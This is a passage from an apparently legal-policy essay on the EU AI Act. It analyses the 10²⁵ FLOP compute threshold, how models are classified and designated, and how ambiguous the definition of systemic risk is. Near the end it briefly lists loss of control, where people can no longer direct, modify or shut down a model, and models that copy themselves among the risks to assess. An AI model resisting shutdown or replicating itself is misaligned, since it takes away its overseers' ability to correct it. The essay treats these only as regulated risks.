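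In a study of this kind, researchers can identify problems, but they cannot tell from 15 interviews how common those problems are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. Kilian had signed the "Stop the Clock" letter on the association's behalf three months earlier.

Most respondents supported the Act's aims. Companies had trouble with several of its terms, and almost all of their examples came from the rules for AI systems:

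- Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL called the rules for "high-risk" systems "neither understandable nor feasible to implement".
- BMW said that the Act and the EU's data protection law define "biometric data" differently.
- BMW also said that the Act's definition of "safety component" did not match the one in vehicle law. This is one of the definitions that the EU rewrote in 2026.

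The comments on general-purpose models were mainly about fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for its own purpose. Respondents did not know when fine-tuning makes them the provider of a new model. A legal technology company adapting a model for several countries asked whether each version would count as new and so lose the transition period for older models. BMW asked who takes on the duties that only the original developer can fulfil. Other companies said they could not see how open-source models had been trained.

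None of the respondents quoted in the findings discusses the definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues propose reforms in nine areas, but only two are mainly about general-purpose models, and there they suggest clearer rules on fine-tuning and open-source models rather than a new definition. The sample partly explains this, since none of the companies the study names is on the Commission's list of signatories and few are likely to have a model with systemic risk. The study is good evidence that companies find the Act hard to apply, but almost no evidence on whether Article 55 is clear to the providers it binds.

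The interviews also include impressions, which can be wrong. One respondent said the Act was about a thousand pages long, but the English version in the EU's Official Journal has 144. Not all companies wanted more detail. SAP, the German software company, asked for principles and more flexibility because "the law cannot predict every single use case".

### Who gains from delay, and what uncertainty costs

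Providers benefit from narrower or later duties even if the definition of systemic risk is clear. They have fewer risks to test for and fewer outside evaluators to admit, they can release models sooner, and they cannot be fined during a pause. Their complaints may still be valid, but given this interest, a company's claim of legal uncertainty is more convincing when the company identifies the wording it finds unclear. In their public statements, Meta, xAI, Google and the chief executives did not identify any such wording in Article 3(65).

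Providers can also benefit from uncertainty, since a company that decides for itself which risks are significant may decide that few are. Civil-society groups continued to raise this concern after enforcement began. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain had sent EU leaders an open letter noting that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to enforce the Act and the Code in full.

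Uncertainty can still be expensive for a provider that wants to comply. The available evidence on its costs is thin, and much of it concerns other parts of the Act:

| Possible cost | Evidence | Rules concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Over-assessment | Karathanasis argues that ambiguous wording causes it | Systemic risk under the AI Act and the DSA |
| Later releases in the EU | Slaughter and May think some providers may delay or withhold products | Mainly the Act's reach over foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU |
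| Legal advice and staff time | A medical software company told Hacker and colleagues that a developer had helped with compliance for about 18 months | Mainly high-risk AI systems |
| Duplicated work | The bank N26 told them that one set of requirements overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules | High-risk AI systems |
| Lost customers | Companies told them that some clients hesitate to use AI for fear of breaking the law | The AI Act in general |

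None of these sources measures how much uncertainty about systemic risk costs a provider. That would be difficult because a provider would have to evaluate its models and pay lawyers even if Article 55 were completely clear. Only the extra spending counts as a cost of uncertainty, and companies seldom report it separately. Few companies have models with systemic risk, so a researcher would also need detailed figures from most of them.

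More precise rules may not be cheaper to comply with. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that principles-based rules can lower compliance costs because each company can comply in a way that suits its business. They add that such rules need further guidance from regulators to reduce legal uncertainty. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

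## Whether a provider can tell that its model is covered

A provider can usually tell whether it has the extra duties, because the Act links them to an amount of computation that the provider can calculate. It is harder to tell for very capable models that needed little computation, specialised scientific models, and models that one company builds from another's.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) answer many of the questions about such models. They do not bind providers, but they set out the interpretation on which the Commission bases its enforcement.

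### A capability test that moves

A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Carey (*Regulating Uncertainty*, 2025) calls this definition recursive because what counts as high-impact depends on what the best models can do at the time. Each major release can therefore change which models qualify.

The Commission accepts this and interprets the term as a required level that it expects to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve".

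The definition also leaves open how close to the best a model has to be. On a literal reading, only a model that equals the current leader "matches" it, and different models may lead on different tasks. Article 51 refers to indicators and benchmarks without naming any. The Commission can add them by delegated act, which lets it amend or supplement details of a law. This is unlikely to happen soon, because an internal Commission note put the criteria for systemic risk among the matters to set aside in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

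*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older model loses its classification even though its use and risks have not changed. When progress slows, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced.

The first of these problems may be smaller in practice. An older model that used enough computation still falls under the Act's presumption, no matter how far its rivals have advanced. Article 52 also gives the provider no procedure for having the model removed from the class on that ground. The provider can argue against classification when it notifies the Commission, but only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can be reassessed later.

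### A threshold that a provider can calculate

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total used to train a model is its "training compute". Without this presumption, providers would have only the capability test to go by, and they would have good reason to call the classification unclear.

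Meyers and colleagues explain that supporters of compute thresholds point out that providers can measure compute objectively and early, and that outsiders can verify it. The legislature reasoned similarly. According to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and providers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

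For many language models the calculation is short. The Guidelines give this approximation for large "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. The formula multiplies by 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

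| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

Neither result is close to the threshold. Providers may use any method of estimation, including multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and average utilisation. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. It therefore leaves real doubt about whether a model exceeds the threshold only if it falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

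The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so later training can push the smaller model past it. The model is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold, and each further token takes 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹¹, FLOP. Training on another 8.8 trillion tokens would bring it to the threshold.

A model trained on synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can reach the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations with far fewer training tokens. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates its own training text and the provider keeps one token in ten. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on it, and the Commission also counts the compute used to generate the discarded tokens. The model would then pass the threshold after training on about 2 trillion of the kept tokens.

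The Commission expects a provider to estimate its model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring the model's compute, even after release.

### Which compute counts

The Act does not list everything that a provider has to include. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the Guidelines apply it to the common cases:

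| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The earlier training of any existing model whose parameters the provider merges in or starts from | Training a larger model from which the provider distils this one |
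| | Experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

The exclusion for distillation matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can perform almost as well with a fraction of the compute. Meyers and colleagues think it is likely to inherit the large model's risks. They read the Guidelines as treating the two as one model if the same provider makes both, but not if another company does the distilling. A competitor's distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold.

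Critics also object to using compute at all. Carey argues that a model below the threshold could still pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a model far above it might pose none. Meyers and colleagues add that companies and regulators will spend their effort counting operations, or finding ways to keep the count low, when they should be examining risks.

These are reasons to think the threshold is bad policy, but they do not make it unclear. Carey goes further and says that the threshold gives no certainty about the future because it comes from observing past models. That seems wrong about coverage, since a provider can apply the number to a training run that has not yet begun, wherever the number came from.

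### Capable models below the threshold

A provider whose model stays below 10²⁵ FLOP cannot be certain that it is outside the class. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class whatever its compute, and the presumption is only one way of showing those capabilities. More efficient training makes it more likely that a model below the threshold will have them.

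The Guidelines only partly resolve the problem. They state that, until the Commission adopts a delegated act with further criteria, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has systemic risk. The provider of an efficient model below the threshold therefore has no duty to notify. But the Guidelines also state that a provider must comply with the other duties from the moment its model meets the capability condition. Such a provider could have to assess and mitigate systemic risks without any indication that these duties apply to it.

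This is the weakest point in the classification rules. If the Commission fined such a provider for the period before any warning, the provider could argue with some force that it could not have foreseen liability. Designating the model first would be safer for the Commission.

### Contesting the classification

A provider that notifies the Commission reports its compute to two significant figures and explains its method. If it also argues that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission assesses whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, along with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results.

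Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the provider see the Commission's file and comment on a draft decision, and the final decision must give reasons. The provider must carry out the extra duties in the meantime, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission can reverse its acceptance if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to be substantially wrong or incomplete.

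What a provider has to prove depends on whether the Act contains one test or two. Article 51 suggests one, because high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. But Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, "although it meets that requirement", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. This suggests a second test, since the argument would be pointless if high-impact capabilities were always enough.

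Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh conclude that a model is covered only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). If capabilities alone were enough, they argue, a very advanced model would be covered even if it had near-perfect guardrails and posed no such risk.

The Commission rejects that example. A provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build, because in the Commission's view the model still poses risks that the provider has to keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can instead use those safeguards to fulfil its duties under Article 55. This makes sense, because otherwise a provider that had safeguards could avoid the duty to maintain them.

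The two interpretations differ less than they appear to. Under Recital 112, a model that meets the threshold is *presumed* to have systemic risk, which leaves room for a second test, but as an exception that the provider has to prove. The Guidelines also accept that a model with high-impact capabilities may, in rare cases, present no systemic risks. They rule out safeguards as grounds for this but do not explain what would persuade the Commission. A provider can therefore predict whether its model will be classified as having systemic risk much better than whether an argument against that classification will succeed.

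Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh propose that the Act define systemic risk separately from specifying which models have duties. The legislature could then openly choose a threshold for those duties for practical reasons, such as clarity or sparing small companies, without implying that less advanced models pose no systemic risk.

### Designation under Annex XIII

Annex XIII gives seven criteria for the Commission's own designations:

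- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related measures such as training cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
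- the number of registered end-users.

Carey objects that the Act does not specify whether the Commission must consider all the listed criteria or may choose among them, or how to weigh them. A company with a mid-sized model and 12,000 business customers cannot tell from the list whether the Commission will designate the model.

The extra duties of a provider designated under the Annex XIII criteria begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation, so it cannot have breached them before then. The vagueness of Annex XIII makes planning harder and gives the Commission a lot of discretion, but it does not expose a provider to a fine for misreading the criteria.

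If a provider passes the compute threshold and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for not notifying.

### ESM3 and the meaning of "general-purpose"

These rules apply only to general-purpose models. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's family of models for designing proteins, is hard to classify because it can do many different tasks, but all of them are in protein biology. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the missing parts.

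Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the extra duties should apply to ESM3. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged, from the model's documentation rather than from tests, that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

The Act's wording supports both answers to whether a biological model such as ESM3 is general-purpose. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality", and the Act does not specify whether generality within one science is enough. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99, however, gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as a typical example. Annex XIII lists biological sequences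 as a type of input or output, which suggests that the legislature had biological models in mind, but the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

The Guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. ESM3 generates none of these, unless "language" includes protein sequences. The Commission also gives models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose.

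The smallest version may also have too little training compute to be covered. Qureshi and colleagues put its compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the usual approximation gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ from their figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The higher number fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. This weakens their case, because the smallest version is the one that anyone can download and that worries them most.

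For now, EvolutionaryScale can be fairly confident that ESM3 is outside Chapter V. The criterion is only indicative, however, and the Commission accepts that an exceptional model may fail it and still be general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to revise the Guidelines and to use this flexibility to designate ESM3. They also suggest amending the Act to let the Commission designate specialised models directly, or using other laws such as export controls. They mainly object that the Act leaves out a dangerous kind of model, which is a criticism of its policy more than of its clarity.

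### Modified and unreleased models

Companies often train someone else's model further, and the Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new one. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

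For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5.2 trillion tokens of further training. The Commission expects few companies to reach that level at present. Companies that Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed in autumn 2025 did not know when fine-tuning made them providers, although the Guidelines had already set the one-third threshold.

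The rule has some odd results. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or only about 1.4 trillion tokens for the same model. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to another company's model that was trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so it is not clear that either company has to notify.

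It can also be unclear whether a company has changed the model at all. Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed definitions from academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), and found that the boundary between a model and the system around it is poorly defined. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture. The Commission's criterion avoids much of this difficulty, because adding a search tool or a filter usually doesn't involve training the model further.

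Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model can be covered even if its developer never releases it. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are "essential" for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its products would have to decide whether that use is essential, which it can't determine by calculation.

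### Whether the threshold will change

The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has grown, though outside counts vary. Carey gives about 25 for 2025. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30 in the research group Epoch AI's data of 7 May 2026. In April, Tech Jack Solutions had reported only 12 "notable" models from Epoch AI's database, so the total depends partly on which models one includes.

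As more models pass a fixed threshold, a smaller share of them are among the most advanced, and more providers have grounds to contest the presumption. The Act provides for this in Article 51(3), under which the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (text as published by ai-act-law.eu).

Pressure to use that power began before the rules applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In its internal note of February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming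 test*, reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The 2026 amendment of the Act left the figure at 10²⁵, and no delegated act appears to have followed.

A provider planning a long training run knows the current threshold but not how long it will last. If the threshold were raised, a model between the old and new thresholds would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it could still have them and be classified as posing systemic risk. Its provider would have to rely on the capability test, which is much less clear. Meyers and colleagues expect compute to matter less as the AI Office gains experience and can judge models by more sophisticated criteria. Those criteria might identify risky models more accurately, but providers would find it harder to predict whether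 their models are covered.

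## Which risks a provider must assess

A provider can be fairly sure that it must assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, but much less sure whether it must assess discrimination, false answers, energy use or lost jobs. Article 3(65) should make clear which risks count, but careful readers disagree about almost every phrase in it.

A risk is systemic only if it meets every condition in the definition. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and able to spread at scale across the value chain. It must also significantly affect the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people or society.

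### "Specific to" the most advanced capabilities

Many of the harms that advanced models can cause also occur with older ones. Whether such harms can be systemic risks depends on what "specific" means, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh set out three possibilities:

- Only the most advanced models cause this kind of harm. This would exclude most risks, even cyberattacks, because older models can also help with them to some degree.
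- The most advanced models make the harm considerably more likely or more severe. Help with biological weapons would count if the newest models gave an attacker much more than older ones do.
- The harm comes from something that the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too. False statements and discrimination would then count, since all language models generate text.

They would prefer the broadest of these but conclude that the Act requires a considerable increase in risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of probability and severity, which is a matter of degree, and under Recital 110 systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. They add that the Commission's Guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as those that set the most advanced models apart, which excludes ordinary text generation.

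This is the most convincing interpretation, but it leaves a provider to compare two risks without knowing how big the difference must be. Suppose that an older model creates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a certain attack, and a new model raises it to 1 in 100. A tenfold increase surely makes the risk specific to the new model. If both models create a chance of 1 in 100, the risk is not systemic, although the new model is as dangerous as in the first case. If the chance rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 80, the increase is 25%, and the Act does not specify whether that is enough. It also does not specify which older model to use for the comparison, which could be last year's best model or the best one that anyone can download.

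The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter also consider this phrase the core of the definition. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. They asked the Commission to state clearly that those duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, presumably because they did not think the Act already made this clear.

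Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act assumes a causal link between capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it. In her view, harm depends heavily on where people use a model and who oversees it. Recital 110 partly addresses this objection by listing misuse, access to tools and the way a provider releases a model among the factors that influence systemic risk. But a provider still has to work out how much of a harm comes from its model's capabilities and how much from a customer's careless use.

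### Harm to people and impact on the market

Article 3(65) contains both "high-impact" and "significant impact", and Karathanasis argues that this repetition makes it ambiguous. His research group, Chair AI Regulation, summarises his paper in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. According to this summary, the unclear wording leads to two interpretations, which raise different problems about where the risk originates and how far it must affect the EU's internal market. Authorities may therefore apply the definition inconsistently, and a provider could admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic.

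The repetition of "impact" is less of a problem than Karathanasis suggests. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparing models, so a model can have them before it has had any impact. "Significant impact" refers to consequences in the EU, and a reader who checks both definitions can tell the source of the risk from its effect.

Deciding when an impact is significant is harder. The Act sets no numerical threshold, and the closest it comes to a scale is Recital 110, which mentions a chain reaction whose harm could reach a whole city, community or field of activity.

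The definition also leaves unclear whether a risk of serious harm to people counts as systemic if it does not affect the market. Read literally, the definition excludes such a risk, because it requires an impact on the market "due to" effects on health, rights or society. For example, if people used a model to make fake sexual images of thousands of women, this would seriously violate the women's rights but might hardly change trade in the EU.

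Hacker and colleagues describe two ways to read "impact on the Union market". The narrow reading counts only economic effects. It fits the Act's origins in product safety law and its main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to pass laws for its internal market. The broad reading treats fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the Union market, so a large-scale violation of rights is itself an impact on that market. Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading but accept that the wording does not settle the matter.

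Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, also doubts that the words "Union market" narrow the definition much. The DSA refers to systemic risks "in the Union", without mentioning the market. But the DSA and the AI Act both rest on Article 114, so Palumbo thinks there may be no real difference between risks to the market and broader social risks that affect it indirectly.

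Recital 110 supports the broad reading, since its examples include harm to democratic processes and it doesn't require any effect on trade. But the market condition would then exclude very little, and lawyers are usually reluctant to read a law in a way that makes some of its words pointless. The choice of reading matters a lot for violations of privacy and dignity, but little for biological attacks or attacks on power grids, which would disrupt the economy anyway.

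### Foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole"

The DSA's list of systemic risks is openly incomplete. Article 3(65) of the AI Act lists the interests that a risk must affect without using "such as", so the list looks closed. Palumbo argues that it is open in practice, because "the society as a whole" has no clear boundary and almost any widespread harm affects society. He suggests that this category could include the automation of work, unemployment and inequality.

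Palumbo adds that the Code names risks that the definition does not list. This is weaker evidence, because the definition lists the interests a risk may harm, while the Code names ways the harm may come about. Losing control of a model, for example, could harm public safety, which the definition mentions. Even if the list of interests is open, the definition still requires a harm to society to be specific to high-impact capabilities, affect the Union market and be able to spread across the value chain.

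Palumbo also finds that "systemic" can describe a risk that comes from a large technological system or a risk to a system that society depends on, such as public debate. Palumbo thinks the term covers both. If a model led employers to reject 100,000 job applicants unfairly, a provider could treat this as 100,000 separate violations of individual rights or as damage to the way the labour market works. A provider can assess the damage to individuals by testing how often its model treats people unfairly. To assess damage to a social system, it would need a theory of how AI models affect that system, and Palumbo finds none that is generally agreed.

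Hacker and colleagues observe that people often treat systemic risk as a "you-know-it-when-you-see-it" concept, which they argue offers little practical guidance. The term has a clearer meaning in finance, where it refers to the risk that one institution's failure will spread to others and endanger the whole system. Their main criticism of the AI Act, however, is that it ties systemic risk too closely to the most advanced models and to the market. They want the concept to cover more.

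The words "reasonably foreseeable" are more familiar to lawyers. They generally refer to what a careful person in the provider's position would expect, regardless of what the provider actually expected. When the technology is new, it is hard to know how much evidence makes a harm foreseeable.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them, based on 86 documents selected from 1,781. The categories include loss of control, warfare, environmental damage and harm to animals. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues used the Act's definition of systemic risk but deliberately did not judge whether the risks were plausible. One careful provider might consider all 13 foreseeable because experts have warned of them, while another might wait for test results or incidents before doing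 so.

The Code favours the more cautious provider. Its signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where science does not yet allow a complete assessment, and agree to consider current trends in adoption and research. Khutsishvili argues that the Act's idea of risk assumes that people can foresee harms and assign probabilities to them, which is difficult for these models. She is right that precise probabilities are often unavailable, but the Code accepts a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" instead.

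### Spreading "across the value chain"

Hacker and colleagues call the spread of risks from a model into other companies' products "vertical" and contrast it with the "horizontal" spread under the DSA, where harmful content passes from one platform user to another. For example, a flaw in a model spreads vertically when hundreds of companies have built the model into their software.

The condition is harder to apply when a terrorist uses the provider's own chatbot to plan an attack. The harm could be enormous, but it might not pass through any other company's product. This risk would fail the condition on a strict reading but meet it on a looser one, which requires only that the same dangerous capability be available in every product that uses the model.

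The grammar also leaves some doubt about whether the risk or its impact is what spreads. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the impact as what spreads. The Code also lists attacks with biological weapons among the systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and it makes no exception for attacks planned with the provider's own product, so its drafters evidently did not adopt the strict reading.

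### Whether the Act builds uncertainty into law

Carey sees a common cause behind these ambiguities. His argument has four steps:

1. When the legislature added general-purpose models to the Act, nobody had reliable knowledge of the large-scale harm they might cause.
2. The legislature did not decide which harms to prevent, and used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for what it did not know.
3. Someone still has to decide, so the task passes to authorities, courts and the people who write the Code, including the providers themselves.
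4. Providers will tend to choose the risks that they can measure, and risks to fundamental rights will lose out.

He concludes that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, making it a lasting part of the legal system when the Act should reduce it.

Carey's argument is persuasive about who decides, but it is less fair to the legislature, which did make some choices. The definition names health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists quite specific dangers. Carey argues that rights would lose out, citing a draft of the Code that moved them to a secondary list. The final version gave them more weight than that draft did, but still not equal weight.

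Carey also borrows an example from fishing. The EU once regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because those were the most likely to produce large offspring. The example shows that a law can go wrong when the science behind it changes. But the rule stayed clear, since anyone could measure a net, so the example does not support a complaint about vague law. Carey accepts that detailed rules are hard to adapt, and he does not suggest leaving general-purpose models unregulated.

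### Four disputed risks

The table compares four possible harms with the two most disputed conditions and with the examples in Recital 110 and the Code, to show how much the disagreements matter in practice.

| Risk | Specific to advanced capabilities? | Effect on the Union market? | In Recital 110? | In the Code's examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Mixed evidence | Probably | Yes | Yes |
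| False outputs at scale | Doubtful | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental effects | Doubtful | Indirectly | No | Yes |
| Job losses from automation | Probably | Yes | Not by name | Not by name |

**Discrimination.** Recital 110 of the AI Act includes "harmful bias and discrimination", so the legislature evidently thought discrimination could be a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues agree, citing research in which implicit bias appeared to increase with model size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. They also argue that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. Discrimination also affects the market when it keeps people out of suitable jobs or makes it harder for them to borrow.

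However, older models discriminate too. The same paper cites work suggesting that developers can reduce certain explicit biases in larger models through further training, and describes the evidence as mixed. Wider use can explain why the impact is large, but it is not a capability and does not make the risk specific to the most advanced models. Given the recital, a provider would still be unwise to leave discrimination out of its assessment before testing its own model.

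**False outputs.** More advanced models tend to make fewer false statements, which counts against including this risk. Hacker and colleagues cite rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. But the risk also depends on how many answers people act on. Suppose people act on 1,000 answers from the older model and 10,000 from the newer one, because it sounds more reliable. At these rates, they would act on 400 false answers from the older model and 2,900 from the newer one.

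If the newer model's convincing style causes the increase, the risk arguably comes from its capabilities. Hacker and colleagues see at best a "narrow road" to including false outputs on this basis, because much depends on how a product presents the information. Deliberate deception is easier to include because the Code covers manipulation separately.

**Environmental effects.** Hacker and colleagues think that environmental damage qualifies as a systemic risk because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. "Reasoning" models use especially large amounts because they do more computation before they answer. Climate change also harms public health and the economy.

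The environmental damage comes from the computers that run the model. If a provider halved the energy a model needs, the damage would fall by half and the model's capabilities would stay the same, so it is difficult to call the risk specific to those capabilities. A signatory of the Code has to consider the environment, but it could reasonably conclude that its model's energy use is not a systemic risk.

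**Job losses** fit the definition of systemic risk well. A model needs advanced capabilities to replace many skilled workers, and the losses would affect the market and spread through the products that other companies build on the model. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues includes large effects on the labour market, and Recital 110 mentions "economic security".

But neither the definition nor the recital mentions employment. Customers usually want a model to save labour, and the savings may benefit other people, so it is debatable whether the overall effect on society is negative. Palumbo notes that such long-term effects can be hard to trace back to AI. A provider might also have to make its model less useful to reduce the risk, and the legislature would probably have said so explicitly if it had wanted that. Taken literally, Article 3(65) covers job losses more easily than discrimination,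 which the legislature probably did not intend.

### What the recital and the Code settle

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is less vague than borderline cases make it look. A risk must meet every condition, so the definition excludes a fault confined to one customer's product and a danger that is just as great with older models.

Recital 110 adds a non-exhaustive list of examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A provider could identify most of the gravest dangers from the definition and the recital alone.

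The Code goes further. Its signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons significantly easier to develop or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
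- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

The Code treats these four risks as systemic for every model it covers, so a signatory does not have to work out whether they meet the definition in Article 3(65). The descriptions of the risks still contain vague words such as "significantly". That vagueness concerns how serious a risk is, which the assessment should determine, but the signatory has to assess the risk regardless.

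The Code is voluntary, so a provider that has not signed it, such as Meta, is not committed to using this list. Such a provider would still struggle to argue that help with biological weapons falls outside the definition of systemic risk, because Recital 110 also mentions such help.

### How signatories look for other risks

The four specified risks are a minimum. The European Commission's text of the Code also requires signatories to search for other systemic risks in three steps:

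1. **List the candidates.** The provider starts with risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a long series of examples, including privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. It also takes account of past incidents and similar models.
2. **Analyse each candidate.** The provider considers the nature of the risk and where it comes from. The Code lists 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour, and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users.
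3. **Decide which candidates are systemic risks.** The provider makes this decision on the basis of its analysis.

The Code gives the least help with the final decision. Its three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) almost word for word. It adds six "contributing characteristics": a risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, develop quickly, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm. These are more informative than the definition, but the Code does not specify how many a risk must have or how much each counts.

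When signatories are in doubt about this part of the Code, they agree to interpret it in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". A provider that consults the Code because it finds the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) unclear can therefore be referred back to that same definition.

Two providers with similar models could follow all the steps and reach different results. The Code requires both to consider discrimination, but one might drop the risk after finding that its new model is no more biased than older ones, while the other might keep it because employers use its model to screen millions of applicants. The Code does not specify which conclusion the AI Office will accept.

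The AI Office could reduce this doubt without changing the law. Signatories must take account of relevant information that the office or the scientific panel communicates to them, so the office could explain when it considers discrimination a systemic risk. Providers would then at least know its view before they finished their assessments.

### How discrimination moved between drafts

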